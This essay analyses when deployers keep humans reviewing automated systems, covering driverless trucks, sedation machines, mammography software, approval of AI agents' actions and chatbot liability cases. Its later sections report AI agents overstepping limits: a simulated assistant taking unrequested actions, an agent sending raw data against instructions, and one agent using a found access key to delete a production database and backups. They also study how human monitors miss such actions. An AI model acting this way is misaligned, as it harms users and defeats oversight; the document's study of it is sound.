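Aurora first sent out a truck with nobody in the driver's seat on April 27, 2025, on the highway between Dallas and Houston. According to Axios' *With a load of pastries, Aurora hits driverless truck milestone in Texas* (2025), the company had tested with people behind the wheel for four years and had completed its safety case, an evidence-based argument that the truck was safe to run without a driver. Urmson wrote that the safety case covered nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests. Less than three weeks after the trip, Aurora put an observer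 in the driver's seat because PACCAR was concerned about prototype parts.

Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* reports that the observers had already been riding in the back on trips likely to meet bad weather, which the system could not yet handle. The truck would pull over by itself, and the observer could then drive it the rest of the way. In Heavy Duty Trucking's *Why Aurora Put Drivers Back Behind the Wheel of Its Autonomous Trucks* (2025), an Aurora spokesperson said that observers never intervene while the truck is driving itself and could sit in any seat. Aurora also said, in Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane* (2026), that limits on driving time do not apply to observers because the system does the driving.

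Aurora's account of the observer's job is hard to reconcile with PACCAR's reason for wanting one. If a prototype part failed at highway speed, a person in the front seat could help only by taking the wheel or braking. An observer who is not allowed to do either is no more useful in the front seat than in the back. PACCAR has not explained this and declined to comment to Axios and Trucking Dive. Urmson did not identify the parts. Aurora's spokesperson said the change did not result from safety concerns or newly discovered technical problems.

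PACCAR may have wanted to protect itself. If a truck with its prototype parts had crashed with an empty driver's seat, the victims could have sued PACCAR as well as Aurora, and the news would have shown a Peterbilt, one of PACCAR's brands. Axios noticed that the Peterbilt logo was missing or covered in the photos Aurora supplied for the launch. Two days before the observer moved, Bleecker Street Research had suggested in a report that the two companies disagreed about when to remove the driver. Bleecker is a short seller, which profits when a company's shares fall, so it had a reason to play up any conflict. If PACCAR did fear lawsuits, its request imposed that caution on Aurora, which was willing to take the risk.

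### Why Aurora agreed

PACCAR had no obvious legal power to insist. Under the Texas Transportation Code's *Automated Motor Vehicle Operation* (2023), an automated vehicle could operate whether or not a person was in it. Aurora also owned the trucks and had approved them for driverless use itself. (Texas has since tightened the rules. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025) implements a law, in effect since September 2025, that requires companies to obtain authorization for commercial driverless vehicles.)

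But Aurora needed truck makers for its future business. It planned to stop owning trucks. PACCAR and Volvo would sell trucks with Aurora's system installed to freight companies, and Aurora would earn a fee for each mile those trucks drove. A quarrel with PACCAR could have cost Aurora much more than the revenue from a few trucks in Texas.

By a rough estimate, observers were cheap at first but would become expensive as the fleet grew. In its *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026), Aurora projects that each truck it runs for the freight company Werner will drive over 225,000 miles a year, which takes about 3,750 hours at 60 miles per hour. If an observer costs $30 an hour, that comes to $112,500 a year per truck, or about $560,000 for a fleet of five. For the 200 trucks Aurora wants to have by the end of 2026, observers would cost $22.5 million a year, more than the $14–16 million in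 revenue the company expects for 2026.

If the observer never intervened, as Aurora says, the observer prevented no driving errors, and the first term of the review condition was zero. With no extra audit cost or delay, the condition reduces to R > c, so an observer was worth having as long as PACCAR's goodwill was worth more than the observer's wages. This condition was easy to meet with five trucks and much harder with 200.

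### How Aurora emptied the seat again

In July 2026, 14 months after PACCAR's request, Aurora launched a second generation of trucks without observers. Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026) reports that Aurora bought these International LT tractors itself and hired Roush Industries to convert them. A roadside assistance specialist may sometimes ride in the back on longer routes, but Aurora says this person does not observe the driving. At the launch, Aurora (2026) said it had completed a new safety case for the truck and its hardware.

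PACCAR had not changed its mind less than a week after the launch, when its chief executive, Preston Feight, said the company had "no plans to take the driver out at this point in time", according to Transport Topics' *Paccar leaves drivers in autonomous trucks for now* (2026). Some Peterbilt trucks do run with empty cabs, using technology from another developer, Kodiak AI. But they carry loads for an energy company on private roads in Texas and New Mexico, where a crash is much less likely to involve a member of the public.

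Aurora's case is the clearest so far:

| Test | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Worked with more autonomy | More than 6,000 miles before the request, with nobody in the driver's seat | Yes |
| Law allowed it | Texas required no person in the vehicle | Yes |
| Deployer chose less | Aurora agreed although it owned the trucks and considered the observer unnecessary | Yes, though by Aurora's account the observer had no control over the truck |
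| Reason on record | A public statement by Aurora's chief executive | Yes, but only from Aurora's side |

Later events support Aurora's explanation. The company told shareholders in advance that its new fleet would run "without a partner-requested observer", and it did run without observers once it began using a different manufacturer's truck. The comparison is imperfect because the new trucks also had better sensors and a more powerful computer. Aurora had driven nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June 2026, but nearly all of them came after PACCAR's request, with an observer on board. Those miles are evidence that the truck can drive itself only if the observers did not intervene.

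A supplier's refusal therefore constrains a deployer only until it can buy elsewhere, and switching can be slow. Aurora had to choose another truck, have Roush install backup systems and test the result. It may face the problem again, because it is still working with PACCAR on trucks that would leave the factory with Aurora's system installed. PACCAR would be building those trucks, so Aurora could not run them without a driver simply by retrofitting them itself.

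### Sedasys, a machine for sedation

Hospitals cannot replace anesthesiologists as easily as Aurora replaced its trucks. Sedasys, a machine made by the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary Ethicon, gave patients the sedative propofol during colonoscopies and examinations of the upper digestive tract. Propofol takes effect and wears off quickly, but too much can stop a patient's breathing, so U.S. hospitals normally have anesthesia professionals give it. With Sedasys, a gastroenterologist and a nurse could give it without an anesthesiologist in the room.

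The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes how the machine worked:

1. The doctor or nurse entered a dose rate. The machine calculated a starting dose from the patient's weight and delivered it over three minutes.
2. It tracked the patient's oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. It also regularly prompted the patient, with a sound and a vibration, to squeeze a handset, and limited increases in the dose according to the response.
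3. If the patient's blood oxygen fell to 92%, it paused the drug and later resumed at a lower rate.
4. If the patient stopped breathing or ran dangerously low on oxygen, it stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it.

Sedasys could reduce or stop the sedative dose on its own, but it could increase the dose only when a person requested it.

The FDA rejected the machine in 2010 over safety concerns and approved it in May 2013 on strict terms. It could give only minimal to moderate sedation, and only to adults who were healthy or had mild illness. Users needed special training, and an anesthesia professional had to be immediately available. According to *Automation and Anesthesia* (Ready, 2015), the FDA wanted further studies of whether that last condition was necessary.

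The main trial did not show that the machine could replace an anesthesiologist. In 2007, researchers at eight sites randomly assigned 1,000 patients to Sedasys or to the cheaper of its two competitors, the usual sedatives given by a nurse under a gastroenterologist's direction. Ready reports that about 2.5% of patients became more deeply sedated than intended. Patients sedated that deeply might need someone skilled at keeping an airway open.

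#### Who would have saved money

Virginia Mason, a Seattle hospital, began using Sedasys in September 2014. Ethicon kept ownership of the machines and charged the hospital about $50 per case. Patients paid nothing for the machine and received no bill from an anesthesiologist. If Virginia Mason had used Sedasys for half of the 14,344 procedures of these two kinds it performed in 2013, it would have paid Ethicon about $360,000 a year.

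The savings would have gone largely to patients and their insurers. Otto Lin, who oversaw quality in the hospital's digestive disease unit, said using anesthesiologists for every colonoscopy was expensive for both. When an insurer pays the anesthesiologist's bill, the hospital's cost of keeping one (c in the review condition) can be close to zero, so switching to a machine at $50 per case raises its costs. Virginia Mason also had reason to switch because it could not find enough anesthesiologists to meet demand.

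The FDA's conditions also reduced the possible savings, especially for small clinics. Suppose an anesthesiologist on standby costs $200 an hour and each procedure room handles two patients an hour. A clinic with one room would pay $100 per patient for standby, while a hospital could spread the cost over five rooms and pay $20. Ethicon's $50 fee would bring the totals to $150 and $70 per patient.

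#### How much the anesthesiologists' opposition mattered

Anesthesiologists had money at stake. A Rand Corporation study found that more than two-thirds of anesthesia services during these procedures went to low-risk patients, the group Sedasys was designed for, at a cost of about $1 billion a year. Ethicon, which paid for the study, had an interest in making such spending look wasteful.

Lin told Ready that Virginia Mason probably could not have adopted the machine if its own anesthesiologists had opposed it. He said they supported it because they knew about the shortage and still handled the high-risk patients. Anesthesiologists at other hospitals could in practice block the machine by refusing to be on standby, which the FDA required. Hospitals also had to avoid alienating anesthesiologists, whom they needed for surgery.

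Anesthesiologists had mixed views of Sedasys. The American Society of Anesthesiologists issued guidelines for the machine in 2014 but did not endorse it. Karen Sibert of Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles thought it would work well for routine procedures but worried about sudden breathing problems with nobody in the room to treat them. John Pawlowski of Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston called the approach the "wave of the future". Kirk Shelley of Yale considered it a positive step, but Yale had no plans to use it. He preferred to let other hospitals take the risk of trying it first.

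Ethicon withdrew Sedasys in March 2016. Gapinski reports in *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System* that only a handful of facilities had used the machine and that the company wanted to invest in products with better growth prospects. Ethicon's parent had recently announced about 3,000 job cuts in its medical device business. A 2015 recall of the machine may also have put off some buyers, but Ethicon did not mention it when explaining the withdrawal.

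The machine's limits explain the weak sales at least as well as the opposition does. Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara warned in *SEDASYS®, airway, oxygenation, and ventilation* (2014) that doctors often need deep sedation to complete these procedures, and that the machine might increase costs. Ready found that more patients and gastroenterologists were choosing deep sedation, which Sedasys could not legally provide. Doctors who were content with lighter sedation could already have a nurse give the older drugs, although patients took longer to recover from them.

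No machine was approved for deep sedation, so a hospital that kept an anesthesiologist for it was not choosing less autonomy. A hospital that kept one for moderate sedation of healthy adults might have been choosing less autonomy, but Ready names no hospital that gave its anesthesiologists' opposition as the reason. Sedasys is therefore best graded "unclear". Anesthesiologists could block the machine in any given hospital, and their opposition probably lost Ethicon some sales, but the product might have failed anyway.

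### What British consumers would let AI do

Customers rarely hold that kind of veto individually, but a company loses money if enough of them stay away. For the FCA's *AI Consumer Research* (2026), the research company Yonder surveyed 5,026 British adults with bank accounts in April 2026. Each person considered AI for one of five financial tasks, first making recommendations, then acting with permission each time, and finally acting alone within rules the customer had set. The table shows the share who would definitely or probably use each version:

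| Task | Recommends only | Acts with permission | Acts alone within set rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving money between accounts | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| Switching financial products | 39% | 31% | 21% |
| Managing insurance | 46% | 39% | 24% |
| Borrowing | 35% | 31% | 21% |
| Saving and investing | 34% | 28% | 20% |
| All tasks | 36% | 30% | 20% |

The person in the loop here is the customer, not an employee. Requiring the AI to ask the customer before each action did not fully reassure people. Of the 16-point fall between the first version and the last, 6 points came when the AI became able to act, but only with that permission. The order of the questions may have exaggerated the decline, because people who have just read about a version with less autonomy may judge one with more autonomy more harshly.

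Much of the reluctance seems to reflect worries about errors and fraud. When the AI only made recommendations, people who expected it to reduce mistakes outnumbered those who expected more mistakes by 20 percentage points, but those who expected more mistakes led by 13 points when it acted alone. When Yonder asked what would make people more likely to use AI for their money, 32% chose clear rules to protect them if something went wrong and 30% chose a proven record of accuracy. A company could address both by promising refunds or publishing its results.

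In the same survey, 24% said that none of the suggested changes would encourage them to use AI, and 42% said one of their main reasons for not using it was that they preferred to talk to a human about money. Only 7% of people aged 75 or over would use an AI that acted alone, compared with 30% of those aged 25 to 34.

Even so, a bank does not need most of its customers to agree. It can let the 20% who are willing switch on the autonomous version and keep asking everyone else for permission. Customer refusal restrains a company much more when it has to choose one arrangement for everybody, as when it closes its call center.

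### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank bring people back

Two companies that automated customer service partly reversed course in 2025. Poor service and poor planning explain much of what happened, so the two cases are weaker evidence than they seem that customers want to deal with people.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, which it compared to the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna kept the assistant, but in May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was recruiting people for customer service again. He said the company had put too much weight on cost, which had lowered quality, and that he wanted customers always to be able to speak to a person.

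Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot to answer calls. In August it reversed the decision and apologized to the employees. The Finance Sector Union, which had challenged the cuts, said calls were increasing and the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer phones. The bank admitted it had not properly considered all the relevant factors when it decided the jobs were unnecessary.

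To distinguish a preference for people from dissatisfaction with bad service, a company would have to look at customers whose problems the bot solved. Suppose it sends 1,000 customers to a bot, which solves 80% of their problems, and 1,000 to staff, who solve 90%. In both groups, 2% of customers leave if their problem is solved and 20% leave if it isn't. The company loses 56 customers from the bot's group and 38 from the staff's. The 18 extra departures come from the bot's higher failure rate, and a bot that solved 90% of problems would prevent them.

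Now suppose instead that 4% of customers leave after the bot solves their problem because they disliked talking to a machine. The company loses another 16 customers, and solving more problems would not bring them back. In the review condition, the 18 departures count toward L, the loss from errors, and the 16 count toward R.

Neither company has published figures that would allow this comparison. Siemiatkowski's remarks about lower quality point to L, because they suggest that the assistant was not good enough for some of the work. His promise that customers can always reach a person suggests that Klarna also saw some R, so Klarna is best graded "unclear". Commonwealth Bank does not qualify. It reversed the job cuts after misjudging how much work would remain for its staff, but it kept the bot and did not decide that a working bot should do less.

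### What people say and what they do

The FCA survey also asked about current behavior. While 13% of all respondents said they would give AI real-time access to their banking and financial data, only about 2% had already given it ongoing access to their data, accounts or software. That 2% represents 14% of the 769 people who already used AI for tasks such as budgeting. Some of the others may not have had a product that offered such access.

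Most people who used AI to choose a financial product checked its advice against information from elsewhere. Depending on the product, 62% to 80% did so, and only 14% to 25% followed the AI's suggestion. The customers did this checking themselves, at no cost to the company that supplied the AI.

Among people who had used AI, 28% were open to the autonomous version, compared with 20% of all respondents. Yonder suggests that willingness could grow as more people become familiar with AI. That may be true, but people who were already open to AI are also more likely to have tried it, so the difference does not show how much experience changes people's minds.

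Some of the willingness may also rest on a misunderstanding. Among people who used AI for personal finance, 41% wrongly believed they would have a formal route to complain or seek redress if a general-purpose chatbot gave them bad investment advice. They might become more cautious if they learned they had no such protection, whether before or after losing money.

A survey that mentions no price or actual product is a poor guide to whether people will buy. Few drivers bought Drive Pilot, but it was expensive and worked only in slow traffic. Lin reported that patients at Virginia Mason were more satisfied with Sedasys because they recovered faster and could leave sooner. Those patients were judging a service that had gone well, whereas people in the FCA survey had to imagine a service and what it might do with their money.

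## When a person reviews the output but catches little

Customers, insurers and auditors who ask for a human reviewer usually expect that person to catch the machine's mistakes. Some reviewers approve almost everything, including the mistakes. The deployer still pays for their time, but the error rate (e_r) is then nearly as high with review as without it.

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's output instead of judging the case independently. A reviewer may accept a wrong answer from the machine, or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. Approval fatigue develops when people handle many requests and stop paying close attention to what they approve, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A clerk checking invoices might trust the software's verdict on the first one of the day because of automation bias, and have stopped reading by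 the two-hundredth because of approval fatigue. Sending the clerk fewer invoices would reduce the fatigue but might not reduce the bias.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. Outsiders can easily mistake any of these for trust. Some of the experienced Claude Code users who approve actions automatically may have decided that the agent deserved more autonomy, while others may just have grown tired of the prompts.

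### Who absorbs the blame

A reviewer who catches few errors can still take the blame for the ones they miss. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) analyzes several well-known accidents involving automated systems, along with the press coverage, and argues that people may assign responsibility to someone who had little control over what the machine did. The nearest human operator becomes a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame and protecting the technology as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. An organization may create a moral crumple zone deliberately or by accident.

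According to Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016), software controls a modern airliner for most of its time in the air, but American regulations make the pilots responsible for the whole flight.

The person blamed for an error does not always pay for it. When an independent radiologist signs a faulty report, the radiologist's insurer may pay part of the damages. When an employee approves a bad payment, the employer normally bears the loss, even if it fires the employee. A company may therefore protect its reputation by blaming its staff, but it saves little money.

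Some operators deserve part of the blame. Amazon attributed the interruption involving its coding agent to an employee's misconfigured access rights, and whoever sets access rights has real control over what an agent can do. Elish's argument is more convincing when the reviewer lacked the information, time or authority to stop the error.

### Thirty years of software for reading mammograms

Radiologists have used software to look for breast cancer since 1998, when the FDA approved a computer-aided detection system that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. Radiologists still read every image and make the decision, so the results depend on how well they judge the software's marks.

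American researchers studied 429,345 screening mammograms from 43 facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities adopted the software during that time, and their results changed as follows:

| Per 1,000 screening mammograms | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls for further tests | 101 | 132 |
| Biopsies | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found | 4.15 | 4.20 |

Biopsies rose by about 20%, while the number of cancers found barely changed. Only 156 of the women screened with the software had cancer, so the study could have missed a modest benefit, but larger studies did not find one either. In an analysis of 1.6 million mammograms summarized by NEJM Clinician, recalls rose after facilities adopted the software, but sensitivity, the share of cancers that radiologists caught, did not change. A later comparison of 323,973 women found a sensitivity of 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without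 it, according to *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*.

False marks probably explain many of the extra biopsies. The software placed about two marks on each case, or about 2,000 marks for every 1,000 women, of whom only five or six had cancer. Radiologists had to dismiss nearly all of these marks, and any false mark they didn't dismiss could lead to a needless test.

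The software could also mislead readers when it left a cancer unmarked. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues gave 20 British film readers 60 cases with the software's output. Thirty were cancers, which the researchers had chosen so that the software failed to mark 20 correctly. The readers caught 52% of the cancers, significantly fewer than a separate group of 19 readers who saw the same films without the software. The difference was largest for the cancers that the software had missed.

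Automation bias would produce this result if readers took a missing mark as a sign that an area was normal. The result occurred even though the researchers had told readers to study the films before looking at the software's output. However, Alberdi and colleagues did not assign readers to the two groups at random, and the software missed far more of these cancers than it would in ordinary screening. The experiment therefore shows how readers may respond to a miss, but it is weak evidence of how many cancers clinics overlooked.

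The software spread despite the weak results. American facilities used it for 5% of digital screening mammograms in 2003 and 83% in 2012, according to *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*. Medicare and many private insurers paid for it, so a clinic could profit from using it even if doing so found no more cancers.

### What Sweden did differently

More recent software did much better in a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read every mammogram without it. The AI group did not have more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in that group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

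*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the workflow, in which software graded each woman's risk, then sent low- and intermediate-risk cases to one radiologist and high-risk cases to two. It also gave the radiologists decision support. Radiologists could therefore spend more time on the women most likely to have cancer. In the older American clinics, software added marks to every case, and the radiologist had to evaluate them.

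The Swedish clinics also gave their software more autonomy by letting it decide which cases would go without a second reader. But part of the improvement must come from better software. The trial tested the software and the workflow together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

Better software does not eliminate automation bias. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists examined 758 cases, half of them cancers, with and without AI support. They caught 307 of the 379 cancers without AI and 284 with it, although false alarms fell from 124 to 53. The researchers had calibrated the AI for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and it may have made the radiologists not suspicious enough of these cases.

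Clinics can keep the AI from influencing radiologists' judgment by hiding its result at first. The same account of the Swedish workflow describes another study in which two radiologists read each case without seeing the AI's assessment. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than conventional reading.

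### How often people catch an agent's errors

In the largest experiment on approving agents' actions, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in 2026. Partway through each session, it replaced one ordinary permission prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the request came early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue cannot be the whole explanation because most testers missed the command even early on.

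Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers stopped only six that it allowed, so having a person review the commands it allowed would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers may have been careless because their own files were not at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval. Its users also pay more attention to broader questions. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, although they approve nearly all its requests to take individual actions.

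People did better with everyday tasks in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Of the 113 participants, 34 had to approve or reject each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. They approved those seven 40% of the time. Some approvals were probably deliberate, since 30 of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven let it post publicly that they were traveling. Excluding the airport call, the approval rate was 32%.

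Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private data. For 114 of their 140 rules, they told the assistant to ask each time. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions it asked about. Participants in every group reported a high degree of control, which suggests that feeling in control is a poor guide to whether a check works.

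#### Prompts that hide the problem

Some errors are hard to catch because the approval prompt does not show them. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks permission to send it. The user sees the correct recipient and a harmless-looking file name, and approves.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested cases like this one on 80 volunteers. With an ordinary prompt, participants approved 55% of unsafe requests. When the display also showed the original instruction, the agent's earlier steps and their combined effect, they approved 24%. But they also refused 14% of legitimate requests, compared with 8% with the ordinary prompt.

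A clearer display does not always make reviewers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a display they had designed to list a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. Only 12 people took part. In an earlier test by the same researchers, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps seemed reasonable.

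Many users respond to poor approval prompts by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, it named a script without showing what the script would do.

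#### Checking finished work

Reviewing an agent's finished work is also difficult. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. The defective code passed the automated checks supplied with the task, although the instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

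Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. A deployer that budgets for the quicker review may therefore get reviews that miss defects.

Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. These numbers are small, but they suggest a problem for reviewers of reliable agents, who may go weeks without seeing a failure.

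### When the code outruns the reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines code review at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of completed code changes per engineer within a year. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. To estimate the effect of AI, they compared the change in each developer's output after adopting it with the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same.

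The company reached its target after ten months. The total number of changes roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an automated reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which people left written comments also fell, from about 39% to 21%, and people approved about half of changes without comment throughout.

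Even so, the share of changes that reversed earlier ones declined slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The human reviews that disappeared may have caught few serious defects, or the automated reviewers may have caught just as many. He and colleagues cannot tell which, and they warn that counting reversals misses many defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. Someone also has to notice a defect before reversing the change that caused it, which may take longer when fewer people read the code.

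### What a weak check is worth

The invented company from the review condition handles 10,000 cases a year, makes 50 errors without review and pays $20,000 for review. Its reviewer originally caught 80% of the errors, but the table replaces that figure with catch rates from the experiments. The experiments involved different tasks, so the amounts show how much the catch rate matters and do not predict what any real company would save.

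| Reviewer | Errors caught | Loss per error at which review breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 80% | $500 |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest display | 76% | $530 |
| Yan, approval of every action | 60% | $670 |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 45% | $890 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, hidden defects | 39% | $1,010 |
| Anthropic, all testers | 13.6% | $2,950 |
| Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $8,000 |

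If each error costs the company $1,000, a reviewer who costs $20,000 and catches 13.6% of the errors prevents about $6,800 in losses. The company should keep that reviewer only if the approval is worth at least another $13,200 for other reasons. The approval might satisfy an auditor (A), keep a customer (R), or persuade a court that the company took due care.

Those benefits depend on other people accepting the approval without asking what errors the review catches. Insurers and auditors may look more closely, and a customer who wanted protection from errors may leave after the first serious error.

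A deployer can measure its reviewers as Anthropic measured its testers, by planting known errors and counting how many they catch. But a company that keeps reviewers mainly for legal protection has a reason to avoid this test, because a record that they miss six errors out of seven could help the other side in a lawsuit.

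## Which of these restraints carry over to AI agents

A restraint that keeps a person in charge of a car or an X-ray may not keep a person in charge of an AI agent. Six features of a setting largely determine whether a restraint works. If nobody can identify a responsible party, or victims cannot prove and claim their losses, the deployer's own loss per error (L in the review condition) includes little of the harm. Loss records let an insurer set a price. Speed and volume make review and delay more expensive. Reversible mistakes usually cost less. If the deployer needs an outside party's agreement, that party can reduce the deployer's revenue (R) by refusing.

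The table includes two AI agents because agents differ from one another about as much as they differ from cars. One pays suppliers for a listed company, and the other writes code inside an AI laboratory.

| Feature | Driverless taxis | Diagnosis | Trading orders | Agent that pays suppliers | Agent that writes code in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for harm | Mainly the fleet's operator | The doctor who signs, sometimes with the hospital | The trading firm | The company | Probably the laboratory, but the law is unsettled |
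| Can victims prove and claim the loss? | Usually | With difficulty, through expert witnesses | The firm itself bears most losses | Yes, from invoices and bank records | Only if they notice the harm and can trace it |
| Loss records | Claims from millions of miles | Many for doctors, few for software | Mostly private | Many for human error and fraud, few for agents | Almost none in public |
| Speed and volume | One trip at a time per car | Minutes per scan | Over a thousand trades a second in Knight's case | Thousands of payments a year | Potentially thousands of actions an hour |
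| Can someone undo an action? | Not a crash | Sometimes, if another doctor catches the miss in time | Rarely, though the firm can resell what it bought | Sometimes, if the recipient or bank cooperates | Usually for code, rarely for a leak or an attack |
| Must an outside party agree first? | Often a regulator, sometimes a vehicle supplier | In the United States, the FDA | An exchange or broker must grant access | No, but an auditor examines the controls | No |

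Speed matters most when nobody can undo the result. Wilk Auslander's *Nine Seconds* describes an agent that ran into a routine obstacle on April 24, 2026, found an access key in a configuration file and used it to delete a company's production database and all the backups in nine seconds. A person monitoring the agent could hardly have read an alert in that time. The company needed either an approval step before the deletion or a key that did not permit deletion.

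### Liability

Liability affected hospitals and carmakers because an injured person could name someone who owed a duty of care. Judges in Canada and Germany have rejected the argument that a deployer isn't liable when its software acts on its own.

The best-known decision is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case from British Columbia. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot said that customers could travel first and apply for the bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the chatbot linked to the airline's bereavement travel page, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for flights that would have cost C$979.48 at the bereavement fare, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

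Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" and called the argument remarkable. It awarded Moffatt the C$650.88 difference, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees. It found the airline negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. A more careful company might have won, but the tribunal did not explain how much care would have been enough.

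Germany's Higher Regional Court of Hamm dealt with the autonomy argument more directly in 2026. A chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, had falsely told users that the company's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. According to the judgment, published by the consumer organization Verbraucherzentrale NRW, Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that no human decision lay behind its answers. The court held that the answers were the company's own conduct because Aesthetify had decided to use the chatbot and could control how it answered.

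The court cited Aesthetify's fix as evidence of that control. After the complaint, the company switched the chatbot off, told it to answer neutrally when asked about specialists, and added a filter that suppressed the German word for "specialist". Liability had narrowed what the chatbot could say, but still no person checked its answers before customers saw them.

In *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper interprets the two cases as a sign that courts may in effect hold companies strictly liable for what their website chatbots tell customers. It also notes that neither decision came from a high-level court, that the German one was still on appeal, and that no similar American case seemed to have been decided by June 2026. However, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code already bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that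 the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) explains that under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is not invalid solely because an "electronic agent" made it, as long as the law attributes the agent's action to the person the contract would bind. If a payment agent orders 1,000 pumps instead of 100, its company probably cannot cancel just because no employee placed the order. Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026) argues for the same approach generally, comparing an AI agent to a human agent who signs contracts in a company's name.

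In China, the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled the other way. Sixth Tone, a news site, reports that an AI system invented a university campus, then told a user named Liang that it would compensate him if it was wrong. The court held that an AI cannot make legally binding promises and that the developer had not authorized this one to speak for it. Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* describes the Chinese approach as based on fault and pragmatic about accuracy. The facts also differ, because Liang asked a developer's AI about somebody else's university, whereas Moffatt asked an airline about its own fares. A company that lets an agent spend from its bank account has authorized it much more clearly than the developer in Liang's case had authorized its AI.

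Developers may have to share the cost. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American court reasoned that a vendor's AI tools could function as an employer's agent, which could make the vendor directly liable, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*. *Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined* describes a directive that European countries must implement by December 9, 2026, which treats software as a product and applies strict liability if it is defective. Both could lower the deployer's L, as could the AMA's proposal for medicine.

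Liability will very likely carry over to agents that deal with customers and suppliers, because the responsible company and the loss are easy to identify. But liability is less likely to make companies keep a person approving each action. Suppose an airline could pay someone C$2 to check each chatbot answer and catch every error. If each error cost the airline C$812, checking would save money if more than one answer in 406 was wrong. But if only one misled customer in 20 made a claim, the average error would cost about C$41, and checking would save money only if more than about one answer in 20 was wrong. An airline would probably repair or withdraw a chatbot with that error rate.

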